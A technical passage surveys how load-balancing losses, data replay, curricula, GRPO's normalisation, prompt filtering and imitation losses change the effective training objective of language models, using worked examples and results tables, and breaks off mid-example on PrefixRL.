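*Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that balances the load across experts without adding a gradient. Each expert has a bias, initially zero, which the router adds to the expert's score when choosing where to send a token. After each batch, the algorithm lowers the bias of every expert that received more tokens than average by 0.001 and raises the others' by the same amount. The bias affects only which experts are chosen, because the layer weights their outputs by their original scores.

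Balancing expert load without an auxiliary loss leaves the language loss as the only loss, but it can still change which available model is best because it restricts the routings the model can use. A token whose best expert is overloaded has to go to a different one.

Wang and colleagues compared their loss-free balancing method with a balancing loss of weight 0.001. In a model with 1 billion parameters, switching from the balancing loss to their method reduced the busiest expert's load from 72% above average to 4% above. It also reduced perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, from 9.56 to 9.50. At 3 billion parameters, perplexity fell from 7.97 to 7.92. Both drops in perplexity correspond to a decrease of about 0.006 in the average loss per token.

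Experiments from 2026 do not consistently reproduce that advantage. Teng, Li and Wen (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training*, and Chen and colleagues each used both methods as baselines for a method of their own.

| Study and model | Test | Balancing loss | Adjusted biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 1B | Perplexity (lower is better) | 9.56 | 9.50 |
| Wang and colleagues, 3B | Perplexity (lower is better) | 7.97 | 7.92 |
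| Teng and colleagues, 746M | Average accuracy on seven tasks | 54.0% | 50.8% |
| Teng and colleagues, 10.3B | Average accuracy on seven tasks | 66.3% | 64.3% |
| Chen and colleagues, 986M active | MMLU, general knowledge | 42.7% | 42.5% |
| Chen and colleagues, 986M active | C-Eval, Chinese exams | 43.9% | 44.0% |

The largest comparison, *Slicing and Dicing* (Li, Rothermel and colleagues, 2026), suggests that differences in settings explain much of the disagreement. It covered over 2,000 models with up to 6.6 billion parameters. The weakest setting, a balancing loss of weight 0.0001 with no bias adjustment, performed worst. Up to 128 experts, no setting was clearly best. With more experts, adjusting the biases hurt performance, and Li and colleagues suspect that steps of 0.001 were too coarse. With 1,024 experts, the average routing probability is just under 0.001, so one step can completely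 change an expert's rank. All these effects were small compared with those of the number and size of the experts.

*OLMoE* (2024), the report on an open mixture-of-experts model, compared training with and without a balancing loss. Adding the loss improved both validation loss and the training loss on language alone within a few billion tokens. This appears to contradict Wang and colleagues, but they compared two ways of balancing rather than balancing with none. An expert that receives no tokens learns nothing, so a balancing loss can bring the model closer to the original objective's optimum in the time available, even though it biases the optimum of the combined objective. *OLMoE* gave the loss a weight of 0.01 but called removing it an important direction for research, because the loss forces the model to use all experts about equally.

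The balancing loss can interfere with other training aids that rely on uneven routing. *Overcoming Data Imbalances with Expert Selection Biases* (2026) steers expert selection during training to help languages with little data. In one version, this lowered validation loss on those languages by 1.26%, but by only 0.43% when the balancing weight was 0.01, ten times the paper's usual value. *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (He, Ding and colleagues, 2026) drops the balancing loss during fine-tuning and lets the router concentrate on the experts that suit the task. Scores were more than 2.5% higher on average than with earlier methods, but the method also keeps some experts permanently active, so the gain can't be attributed to dropping the loss alone.

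### Replaying old data

Fine-tuning on new material can erase what a model learned before. A common protection is to keep training on some of the old data. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) interprets this as adding the pretraining loss, L_old, to the fine-tuning loss, L_new. If a tenth of the training tokens are old, the average loss is 0.9 × L_new + 0.1 × L_old, which is minimized by the same parameters as L_new + 1/9 × L_old. The share of old data therefore sets the weight on the pretraining loss.

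Developers who lack the original data can have the model generate a substitute, as Marek and colleagues did in the Spanish experiment. They also taught Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips, and measured its general knowledge before and after. For replay they used either text the model had generated or public data from another project. A KL penalty on changes in the model's predictions almost eliminated forgetting with either source. Ordinary next-token training on the public data caused more forgetting than no replay.

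The two losses have different minima, which may explain this result. The KL penalty is lowest when the model's predictions on the replayed text are unchanged. The next-token loss is lowest when the model imitates the public data, a mix of text it had not learned before. On text the model itself generated, the two losses differ on average only by a constant, so they share a minimum, although the next-token loss has noisier gradients.

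Replay can also improve performance on the new task. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) trained 150-million-parameter models with only 4 million tokens of target data. With the best amount of replayed web text, the models matched the loss on unseen target text that ordinary fine-tuning would have reached with 1.87 times as much instruction-following data, 1.49 times as much mathematics or 1.09 times as much code. For 8-billion-parameter models, replay raised accuracy by up to 4.5% in web navigation and 2% in Basque.

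Replaying web text moves the minimum of the training loss away from the target data, yet it can still improve performance on the target. The developer wants low loss on new text, and a few million tokens give only a rough estimate of that loss. Kotha and Liang found that repeating the target data too often raised the loss on new text. A term that biases the training loss can therefore bring the model closer to the base objective when data are scarce. When three quarters of the target data had already appeared in pretraining, replay no longer helped and sometimes hurt.

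In reinforcement learning, a replay loss can also be used alongside the reward, as when CoKL protected mathematical ability during chat training. It may need less weight there, because *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that GRPO caused less forgetting than SFT across several models and tasks, even without replay.

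## Curricula, prompt selection and normalised updates

Replay changes the mix of data in each batch. Curricula, prompt filters and normalised updates can also change how much each example counts, even though they leave the rewards and losses unchanged. A curriculum puts easy examples before hard ones, a filter drops prompts that currently give no training signal, and GRPO divides each group's advantages by their standard deviation.

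If a curriculum ends on the full data in its original proportions, it changes only the order of training and leaves the final objective the same. If it favours some examples until the last step, it changes the average that training maximises.

### Curricula that change only the order

Saglietti, Sarao Mannelli and Saxe (2021), in *An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks*, solved a small case of curriculum learning exactly. A fixed teacher network sorts inputs into two classes using only half of their features, and a student network learns from the teacher's labels. The other features are noise, and larger noise makes an example harder.

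Suppose the student trains on the easy examples until the loss stops falling, and then does the same on the hard ones. The loss is convex and has a single minimum for each phase's data, so each phase ends at that minimum wherever it began. The final result therefore depends only on the hard examples.

The final objective therefore depends on which examples the last phase includes. Suppose a model has one parameter θ, the easy examples have loss (θ − 0.8)², and an equal number of hard examples have loss (θ − 1.2)². The average loss is lowest at θ = 1. A curriculum that goes from easy examples to all examples ends at 1, as shuffled training does, but one that goes from easy examples to hard ones ends at 1.2, because the easy examples are no longer in the objective.

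Saglietti and colleagues restored the easy phase's influence on the final parameters by penalising the squared distance from the parameters it had reached. In the example, adding 0.1 × (θ − 0.8)² to the average loss on all the data moves the minimum from 1 to 0.98. The penalty biases the training loss, but it improved accuracy on new examples when few of the features mattered, because the easy phase helps the student model identify the features to ignore. Even without the penalty, the easy-first order sped up learning when the student trained on each example only once, but it barely changed the final accuracy.

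Deep networks have non-convex losses, so the order of training examples can determine which minimum training reaches. In *On The Power of Curriculum Learning in Training Deep Networks*, Hacohen and Weinshall (2019) trained image classifiers on the easiest examples first, then gradually added harder ones until they were using the whole dataset. In their main test, with five classes of small mammals and 50 repetitions, the curriculum sped up learning and gave higher final accuracy than random order. The average gradient on the easiest tenth of the images differed greatly from that on the full set, while the average gradient on a random tenth was nearly the same. The curriculum therefore seems to lead the network towards different minima of an unchanged objective.

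Hacohen and Weinshall also worked out when a curriculum has the same optimum as the full data, which matters for one that never reaches the full data. They score a model on example i by its utility, Uᵢ = e^(−lossᵢ). If the curriculum samples example i with probability pᵢ, then

expected utility under the curriculum = average utility + Cov(U, p),

where Cov is the covariance, summed over the examples. If the same model maximises both terms on the right, the curriculum leaves the optimum where it was. This holds, for instance, when the curriculum samples examples in proportion to the best model's utilities and the variance of the utilities is about the same for every plausible model.

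Suppose model A has utilities of 0.9 on an easy example and 0.5 on a hard one, and model B has 0.95 and 0.4. A has the higher average, 0.70 against 0.675. Sampling only the easy example puts B ahead, 0.95 against 0.90, so the optimum changes. Sampling the two examples in proportion to A's utilities, 0.9 to 0.5, keeps A ahead, 0.757 against 0.754. But developers don't know the best model's utilities before training, and they usually minimise average loss, which can rank models differently from average utility. Finishing training on the full data is a simpler way to protect the original objective.

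### Curricula over a hidden condition

Many reinforcement learning curricula never settle on the original data, because they keep choosing the environments from which the agent seems to have the most to learn. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022) call the resulting mismatch between training and deployment "curriculum-induced covariate shift" in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*.

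The mismatch does no harm if the curriculum still includes every condition that occurs in deployment and the agent can tell which one it faces. A driver who sees ice should slow down, however common ice is. If the ice is invisible, the driver has to choose one speed for icy and clear roads, and the best speed depends on how often ice occurs.

In one of Jiang and colleagues' tasks, the agent crosses up to eight rooms and then eats either an apple or a banana. Only one is right, and the agent can't tell which. The apple earns 3 if it is right, and the banana earns 10. The apple is right 70% of the time, so always eating the apple earns 2.1 on average and always eating the banana earns 3.0. If the curriculum makes the apple right in 80% of its levels, the apple earns 2.4 on average in training and the banana 2.0. The best policy in training is then to eat the apple, which earns 0.9 less per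 episode in deployment than eating the banana.

Jiang and colleagues compared three ways of choosing levels. Prioritized Level Replay, an adaptive curriculum, did worst, because the share of apple levels swung back and forth during training. Drawing whole levels at their true frequencies gave an average return of about 1.0, because the agent rarely learned to get through the rooms. The best method let the curriculum choose the rooms but drew the correct fruit at its true frequency.

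Identical prompts to a language model can have different right answers when the answer depends on something the prompt doesn't state. If 70% of the people who ask how many millilitres are in a pint mean the American pint, the best single answer is 473. A sampler that favours prompts the model gets wrong will over-represent the British cases, and once they exceed half of the training prompts, the best answer in training becomes 568.

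Drawing the hidden condition at its true frequency prevents this, but the agent then rarely practises the rare cases. In SAMPLR, Jiang and colleagues' method, the curriculum still chooses the level. At each step, a second simulator copies the agent's situation and redraws the hidden condition from its true distribution, given what the agent has experienced so far. The agent's action is simulated in this copy, and the update uses the resulting reward and next state.

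Their proof assumes the policy can choose a separate action after every history. The curriculum changes how often each history arises but not which action has the highest true expected value after it, so the optimum stays the same. This is the shared-optimum argument applied to histories instead of prompts. SAMPLR also requires knowledge of the true frequencies and a simulator that can return to any state.

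The second test was a driving simulation with invisible ice, which covers about 6% of the road on average under the true distribution. The table gives average returns over ten runs on new tracks.

| Ice on the test road | True frequencies | Uncorrected curriculum | Curriculum with ice at its true frequency | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
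| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |

SAMPLR maintained performance under normal conditions and improved it on icy roads. The uncorrected curriculum performed worst everywhere. It had trained the agent too little on ice, because clear tracks offer higher returns, which made them look like better opportunities to improve.

The weights an adaptive curriculum gives to tasks depend on the learner as well as on the rule. *Training Stability Under Adaptive Curricula* (Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues, 2026) reports that Prioritized Level Replay kept favouring complex physics tasks that the agent almost never solved. Limiting the size of the network's parameters and changing how it predicted values improved results under the same rule.

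### The objective that GRPO climbs

The update rule can also change prompt weights. Han and Hu proved that subtracting a baseline leaves the objective unchanged. Bay and Yearick (2026) confirm in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that, in GRPO's advantage, only the division by the standard deviation changes the objective.

Davis and Recht derive the new objective in a few steps. With rewards of 1 and 0, the expected reward on a prompt is its pass rate p, so the undivided update follows ∇p. The standard deviation of the reward is √(p(1 − p)), so in a very large group the divided update follows

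∇p / √(p(1 − p)).

The function 2 arcsin √p has the derivative 1/√(p(1 − p)), so by the chain rule the divided update is its gradient. GRPO therefore optimises the average of this function over prompts instead of the average pass rate. A small gain in pass rate has a weight of 2 at p = 0.5, 3.3 at p = 0.9 and 10 at p = 0.99.

Rejection sampling climbs a different function. It samples M responses and trains on the right ones as if they were demonstrations, giving each prompt the same total weight. The average gradient of log π over right responses is ∇p/p, which is the gradient of log p. Prompts with no right response drop out, so with finite M the objective is, up to a constant,

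−[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + … + (1 − p)ᴹ/M],

which approaches log p as M grows.

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes an update, MaxRL, with the same objective and a baseline to reduce noise. The paper shows that following this update is equivalent to maximising pass@1 + pass@2/2 + … + pass@M/M, where M is the number of samples. The practical version stops one term earlier. Drawing more samples therefore moves the objective closer to log p, whereas in the undivided update it only reduces noise.

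The table compares the weights on a small gain at different pass rates. The row for GRPO in groups of eight comes from Davis and Recht's formula for finite groups.

| Update | Function of p | 1% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No division | p | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO, very large groups | 2 arcsin √p | 10 | 3.3 | 2 | 3.3 | 10 |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | finite-group version | 2.6 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
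| Rejection sampling, 8 samples | log p, cut off after 8 terms | 7.7 | 5.7 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Rejection sampling, unlimited samples | log p | 100 | 10 | 2 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

GRPO's weights vary much less between prompts when groups are small, and they cannot exceed √(G − 1) in a group of size G. With groups of eight, a prompt with a 1% pass rate usually produces only wrong answers and therefore no update. This offsets most of the extra weight the prompt gets when a right answer does appear.

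Bay and Yearick estimated the effect on Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with recorded pass rates for Llama-3.1-8B. Problems with pass rates below 10% or above 90% would supply 13.9% of the total update without the division, and 24.7% with the division and very large groups. In a simulation with groups of eight, the division raised the share only from 14.3% to 17.0%.

### When the weights matter

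All these functions have the same optimum if the model can solve every prompt. If it can't, the choice of function determines which prompts it improves on at the expense of others.

Suppose model A has pass rates p of 0.99 and 0.50 on two prompts, and model B has 0.90 and 0.60. B has the higher average pass rate (0.75 against 0.745) and the higher average log p. But A scores higher on GRPO's objective, the sum of 2 arcsin √p over the prompts, which is 4.51 for A and 4.27 for B. Under this objective, a 9-point gain on the nearly solved prompt outweighs a 10-point loss on the harder one, and the same is true with groups of eight.

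No choice of weights is neutral. *CurveRL* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) treats a prompt's weight as a change in how often the prompt effectively appears in the data. For example, if half of the prompts have a pass rate of 50% and half have a pass rate of 99%, giving them weights of 2 and 10 respectively has the same effect as training with equal weights on a set in which 83% of the prompts have the 99% pass rate. Sun and colleagues conclude that the best weights depend on what the developer values. Equal weights are right only if the mix of prompts in the training set matches the developer's priorities.

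*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* found that the choice can matter a great deal. The researchers trained 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models for 1,000 steps on about 50,000 mathematics prompts. The paper's method, MaxRL, matched or beat GRPO on four tests. With a perfect checker to pick out correct answers, GRPO needed 2.3 to 19.2 times as many samples as MaxRL to reach the same coverage.

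On a smaller model trained for 50 passes over GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, MaxRL was slower than GRPO at first but overtook it after about 30 passes. The researchers suspect that GRPO's extra weight on very easy prompts makes the model's answers less varied, but have not tested this explanation.

### Averaging over the tokens of a response

GRPO also divides each response's loss by the number of tokens in the response. In a right answer with an advantage of +1, each token gets a weight of 0.01 if the answer has 100 tokens and 0.0025 if it has 400. In a wrong answer with an advantage of −1, the weights are the same size but negative. Training therefore reinforces each token more in short right answers than in long ones, and penalises each token less in long wrong answers than in short ones.

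For a fixed baseline b and reward R, the update follows the gradient of the expected value of (R − b)/length. Dividing by length makes the baseline affect the objective too, because b/length depends on the response. With b = 0.25, a wrong answer scores −0.0025 at 100 tokens and −0.00025 at 1,000. Right answers still score above wrong ones, so a model that can solve the prompt should still solve it. When every answer is right, the advantages are zero and the update no longer favours any length.

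*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that this bias may explain part of the steady growth in response length during DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training, which people had attributed to better reasoning. Many open-source versions of PPO also divide by length. The paper suggests this practice comes from pretraining code, where it is harmless because every sequence has the same length. Its remedy, Dr. GRPO, removes the division by length and by the standard deviation.

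*RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that training on both right and wrong responses produced longer outputs than training on right ones alone, which supports the explanation. But the length bias does not explain every difference between the effects of right and wrong responses. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on only right or only wrong responses and found the same performance trends after removing the bias.

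### Dropping prompts and drawing more samples

A group of G responses gives no reward signal if all are right or all are wrong. For a prompt with pass rate p, this happens with probability pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ, which is 43% for a 10% pass rate and groups of eight. Bay and Yearick estimate that 44% of Big-Math prompts would give no signal in groups of eight, and 17% in groups of 64.

DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards these groups and samples more until the batch is full. The effect on the objective depends on what replaces a discarded group:

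- A new prompt drawn at random leaves the balance between prompts unchanged. The discarded group would have contributed nothing, so refilling the batch only makes the average update larger. (A KL penalty in the loss does act on such groups, so discarding them removes that penalty.)
- Another attempt at the same prompt changes the balance. With groups of eight, a 1% prompt produces a usable group only 7.7% of the time, so retrying until one appears raises its weight in the table from 2.6 to 34. The weight of a 50% prompt stays at 1.9.

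Screening prompts once, before training, has a more lasting effect. It gives rejected prompts a weight of zero, which changes the optimum even for an ideal model. *Reinforce-Ada* (Xiong, Ye and colleagues, 2025) cites a project that kept only prompts with two to five right answers out of eight. Such a screen keeps a prompt with a 10% pass rate only 19% of the time. Many prompts that look impossible in a small sample can be solved with more attempts. On one set of problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gave a right answer in 26.5% of single attempts, but solved 81.3% of the problems at least once in 256 attempts.

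Xiong and colleagues propose drawing more samples for hard prompts. If the number of samples is proportional to 1/p, where p is the prompt's pass rate, and every response counts equally, training maximises log p. With 20 responses split between prompts with pass rates of 0.1 and 0.9, the hard prompt gets 18 and the easy one gets 2, so the hard one has nine times the weight. If the code first averages the undivided update within each prompt, both prompts have the same weight, and the extra samples reduce noise without changing the objective.

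Multiplying the gradient on a hard prompt by 1/p would give the same expected weight without extra samples, but it cannot help when none of the sampled answers is right. Xiong and colleagues' main method combines extra sampling with gradient weighting. It draws samples in proportion to 1/√p and multiplies the gradient by a further 1/√p. They report that learning was up to twice as fast with their methods as with GRPO for the same total number of samples.

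A developer who wants the extra samples but not the new objective can use importance weights. If the sampler picks example x with probability q(x) and the base objective gives it probability d(x), multiplying its gradient by d(x)/q(x) restores the original expected gradient:

Σ q(x) · [d(x)/q(x)] · ∇p(x) = Σ d(x) ∇p(x).

The correction fails for any example the sampler never picks, so it cannot undo the effect of a filter that removes prompts altogether. Examples the sampler rarely picks get very large weights, which add noise.

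### Evidence that the bias may be small

In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou (2026) trained the 1-billion-parameter model OLMo-2-0425-1B on GSM8K for 80 steps, using four variants of GRPO's normalisation. The first divided by a constant instead of the response length. The second, Dr. GRPO, also dropped the standard deviation, and the third also removed the baseline. The fourth divided by the group's mean reward, as in MaxRL. The variants' average scores over two runs ranged from 49.7% to 53.7%, and two runs of the same variant differed by 0.2 to 1.8 points. Dr. GRPO scored 52.9% and 54.4%, compared with 52.6% for one run of standard GRPO.

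Hou concludes that these choices matter little at this scale, but ran each variant only twice. The results also spanned four points, more than a third of what standard GRPO gained over the starting accuracy of 42.3%. The experiment measured only single answers over a short run, whereas *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* found its largest differences after long training or with many samples per problem. The wording of the prompt clearly mattered more. Adding three worked examples raised the untrained model's accuracy from 0.08% to 18.3%. Without them, 99.4% of groups would have contained no right answer, and no normalisation can extract a signal from such groups.

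Yu, Sangineto and colleagues (2026), in *Informed Masking*, tested importance weights directly. They trained a diffusion language model, which writes by filling in masked tokens in any order. Training normally masks random tokens and has the model restore them. Yu and colleagues instead favoured masking tokens that the surrounding text largely determines, which changes how much each token counts. They compared this biased version with one that multiplied each token's contribution by the ratio of its probability under random masking to its probability under their masking.

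| Strength of the preference | MATH-500, biased | MATH-500, reweighted | Countdown, biased | Countdown, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random masking) | 35.5% | – | 60.6% | – |
| 0.5 | 37.3% | 37.2% | 61.3% | 62.4% |
| 1.5 | 37.0% | 37.1% | 63.3% | 63.0% |
| 2 | 36.9% | 36.8% | 66.2% | 65.1% |

The two versions differ by at most 0.2 points on mathematics and 1.1 points on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, and both beat random masking every time. So most of the gain seems to come from choosing better tokens to mask rather than from the change in weights.

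The reweighted version corrects the weights only approximately, although Yu and colleagues describe it as unbiased. The formula uses each token's probability of being picked first, but the method picks several tokens without repeats, so a token's probability of being included is not proportional to that. If the method masks every token, for instance, no correction is needed, yet the formula still gives the tokens unequal weights. The experiment also reweights tokens within a response, so it provides little evidence about trade-offs between prompts.

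## Demonstrations, hints and imitation losses

If the model never solves a problem, every sample gets a reward of 0, and no choice of prompts or weights helps. Correct solutions from an expert, called demonstrations, can supply a training signal. The expert is usually a stronger model, but it can be a person or the same model after thousands of attempts. The effect on the final objective depends on whether the model is trained to imitate the demonstrations before reinforcement learning, trained to imitate them during it, or only shown them.

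### Warm starts

The most common use of demonstrations is a warm start, in which the model undergoes SFT on them before reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning stage has no imitation loss, so a warm start doesn't change the optimum. The demonstrations do affect the objective if that stage has a KL penalty with the warm-started model as its reference policy, because the penalty then penalizes departures from the behavior learned from the expert.

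When training combines supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning in separate stages, the later stage sets the final objective. *SRFT* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares both orders on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, averaging accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks. Reinforcement learning alone reached 49.4%, and SFT followed by reinforcement learning reached 52.5%. Accuracy was 37.4% when SFT came last, where training maximises imitation and no longer uses the reward.

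Even when a warm start leaves the objective unchanged, it can stop the model from trying the responses it needs to find. In *Reuse your FLOPs*, Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 mathematics problems that a version of Llama-3.1-8B had failed in 512 attempts each. They kept sampling until the model had solved every problem once, then used those solutions for a warm start with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). This raised pass@1 after reinforcement learning, but pass@64 began to fall after about 100 updates. The average entropy of the model's next-token choices dropped sharply during SFT and later fell as low as 0.01. A choice between two tokens with probabilities of 99.9% and 0.1% has an entropy of 0.008, so 64 samples from such a model are little more useful than one. Setlur and colleagues expect that more demonstrations would reduce the problem but require more compute at the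 start.

The best length for a warm start varies by task. In *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025), SFT on solutions from DeepSeek-R1 first lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then raised it above its starting level, and finally lowered it slightly. On AMC competition problems, accuracy after reinforcement learning was 58.4% with a long, tuned warm start, 52.5% with a single pass through the demonstrations, and 52.1% with no warm start. On tool-use tasks with a smaller Llama model, the long warm start did worst, at 76.1%, compared with 77.2% for the single pass and 77.1% for no warm start.

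### Imitation losses that stay and imitation losses that fade

Developers can also imitate the expert during reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues write the combined loss as

(1 − μ) · L_GRPO + μ · L_SFT,

where μ, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of imitation. A warm start is the special case in which μ drops from 1 to 0 in a single step.

A constant μ pulls the optimum towards the expert. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the expert is right with probability q, and the reinforcement learning part is the plain pass rate p. Training then maximises

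(1 − μ)p + μ[q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p)].

Apart from a constant, the second part is −μ times the forward KL divergence from the expert. Setting β = μ/(1 − μ) in the forward KL formula from the section on KL penalties therefore gives the best pass rate.

| μ | Expert always right | Expert right 80% of the time | Expert right 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100% | 82% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 89% | 45% |
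| 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 91% |
| 0.05 | 100% | 99.0% | 96% |
| 0.02 | 100% | 99.6% | 98% |

A permanent imitation loss biases the optimum unless the expert is always right. Even then, if a question has several right answers, the loss pushes the model to give them in the same proportions as the expert.

If μ fades to zero, the loss preserves the optimum in the limit, like the fading advice in Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping. *Augmenting GAIL with BC for sample efficient imitation learning* (2020) sets the weight to α₀ᵗ at update t. With α₀ = 0.99, the weight is 0.37 after 100 updates and 0.007 after 500. The remaining objective, GAIL, is also a form of imitation. It trains the policy to produce behaviour that a second network, trained to tell the two apart, cannot distinguish from the expert's.

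Zhang and colleagues lowered the imitation weight μ from 0.9 to 0.05 over the first 200 updates and then held it there, so their schedule still biases the optimum slightly. It beat constant weights of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02. Of these, 0.02 did the least harm, but it gave no significant improvement over reinforcement learning alone. A constant 0.02 leaves the final optimum closer to the base optimum than 0.05 does, so a less biased optimum can't explain why the schedule did better. Its advantage seems to come from strong imitation early in training.

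Another variant ties the imitation weight μ to the learner's success, with μ = max(0, τ − average reward). The weight is exactly zero once the average reward reaches the threshold τ, but the imitation loss remains in place if the learner rarely gets that far. On the tool-use tasks, τ = 0.5 gave 78.1%, compared with 77.1% for reinforcement learning alone, while τ = 0.7 gave only 75.6%.

*EaDex* (2026) compared fixed and fading weights on nine tasks with robot hands, using cheap, noisy demonstrations. Lowering the weights as the policy learned to make contact with objects raised the average success rate from 23.5% to 36.5%.

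Experiments have given conflicting results on how much harm a permanent imitation loss does. In *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) added an SFT loss to reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The model averaged 40.1% on six mathematics benchmarks, below both reinforcement learning alone (45.5%) and SFT alone (44.1%). Fu and colleagues summed the two losses on the same base model and found that it learned more efficiently than with a warm start and outperformed reinforcement learning alone. Different settings probably explain the conflict. In Yan and colleagues' experiment, imitation made the model's responses excessively long.

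### Expert solutions in the training batch

LUFFY, the method that Yan and colleagues propose, puts one DeepSeek-R1 solution into each GRPO group alongside seven of the learner's own. The group's average reward then determines how strongly training imitates the expert. If all seven of the learner's attempts fail, the average is 0.125 and the expert's solution gets an advantage of 0.875. If six of the seven succeed, the expert's advantage is only 0.125, and if all seven succeed, it is zero. (LUFFY leaves out the division by the standard deviation.)

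Training on the expert's solution requires a correction because the learner didn't write it. An importance weight, as in the previous section, would restore the exact gradient of the learner's expected reward. Here the weight is the learner's probability of the whole response divided by the expert's. In practice, a learner gives a long expert solution almost no probability, so the weight is usually close to zero and occasionally enormous.

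LUFFY departs from the exact gradient in three ways:

- It uses a separate ratio for each token instead of one for the whole response.
- It sets the expert's probability to 1, which avoids recomputing probabilities for a model that splits text into different tokens. This is correct only if the expert always writes the same solution.
- It replaces each ratio r with r/(r + 0.1), which gives unlikely tokens more influence.

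The paper's theorem guarantees convergence to a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, if the weights stay within fixed bounds and the expert distribution is genuine. It therefore doesn't show that the practical version has the same optimum as the base objective.

The second version of CHORD, from Zhang and colleagues, keeps μ at 0.1 and multiplies each expert token's SFT loss by p(1 − p), where p is the learner's probability for that token. This concentrates imitation on tokens the learner is unsure about. In *MOER*, Zhong, Yang and colleagues (2026) compare several such rules, including their own, and conclude that all are softened forms of SFT. The table gives the weight of an expert token's log-probability gradient before any advantage or overall coefficient is applied.

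| Rule | Learner's probability 1% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| LUFFY without the last change | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| LUFFY | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| CHORD | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| MOER | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Without the last change, LUFFY mostly reinforces tokens the learner is already likely to produce. That version improved quickly at first, but its entropy collapsed and its final accuracy matched that of ordinary reinforcement learning. The full method, which is further from the exact gradient, kept improving. It averaged 50.1% in mathematics, compared with 48.2% for a warm start followed by reinforcement learning. On three tests outside mathematics, it averaged 57.8%, compared with 44.8% for the warm start.

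LUFFY stops pulling the learner towards the expert on any problem the learner always solves, whatever the style of its solutions. So if the learner can solve every problem, an always-correct policy can stay unchanged. On problems the learner cannot solve, it keeps imitating the expert, which can reduce its accuracy on other problems.

CHORD pulls the learner toward the expert whether or not the learner succeeds, so its bias is permanent. The token weights reduce that bias, but the imitation term is still largest when the learner copies the expert with certainty. CHORD reached 62.5% on the AMC problems, 4.1 points above the best warm start. Its mathematics responses averaged 2,444 tokens. The version with ordinary SFT and a fading weight μ averaged 6,081, close to the expert's 6,132, so fading the weight didn't remove the expert's style.

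SRFT, the method of Fu and colleagues, applies both an SFT loss and a reinforcement learning loss to the demonstrations, and only a reinforcement learning loss to the learner's own samples. The model's entropy controls the balance between the two kinds of loss. The exact gradient of expected reward has no term matching the SFT loss, so that loss biases the optimum while its weight is above zero. SRFT averaged 59.1% on the five benchmarks, 6.6 points more than a warm start.

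These gains are less certain than they look, because each paper reports the best result for its own method. When Zhong and colleagues retrained the competing methods on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, LUFFY averaged 48.4%, 0.2 points above the warm start, and CHORD averaged 45.2%, no better than reinforcement learning alone. CHORD was designed for models that already have an established response style, which may explain part of the difference.

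### Starting from part of a correct solution

PrefixRL, from Setlur and colleagues, uses expert solutions without imitating them. It appends the beginning of a correct solution to the problem and rewards the model for finishing correctly. Training computes no gradient on the tokens in this prefix. The model practises on both the prefixed problems and the original ones, so the objective is

J_prefix(π) = J(π) + (sum of π's success rates on the prefixed problems),

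where J(π) is the sum of the policy's success rates on the original problems.

Setlur and colleagues prove that every policy that maximises J_prefix also maximises J, under two conditions:

- Every solution that supplies a prefix is correct.
- The set of policies the model can represent includes one that writes exactly these solutions, with probability 1, for all the problems at once.

The proof compares any policy with this ideal one, μ*. Let m be the number of prefixed problems. No success rate exceeds 1, so J_prefix(π) is at most J(π) + m for every policy. The ideal policy reaches this limit: it solves every original problem, and given the start of one of its own solutions, it writes the rest. Its score is J* + m, where J* is the highest possible value of J. If π̂ maximises J_prefix, then

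J(π̂) + m ≥ J_prefix(π̂) ≥ J_prefix(μ*) = J* + m.

Subtracting m gives J(π̂) ≥ J*, so π̂ is also optimal on the original problems.

This is a case of the shared optimum, since the second condition guarantees a policy that is best on every original and prefixed problem. The converse of the theorem fails, because a policy that solves every original problem by its own method but can't continue the expert's is optimal for J but not for J_prefix. If the model's behaviour can vary independently for every piece of text, the added requirement to continue the expert's method affects only prefixes the model would never write itself.

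The guarantee can fail when the model is too limited to meet the second condition. Suppose a small model must settle for one of two policies:

| Policy | Solves the original problem | Finishes from a prefix | J_prefix with three prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 50% | 0.6 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.1 |
| B | 40% | 90% | 0.4 + 3 × 0.9 = 3.1 |

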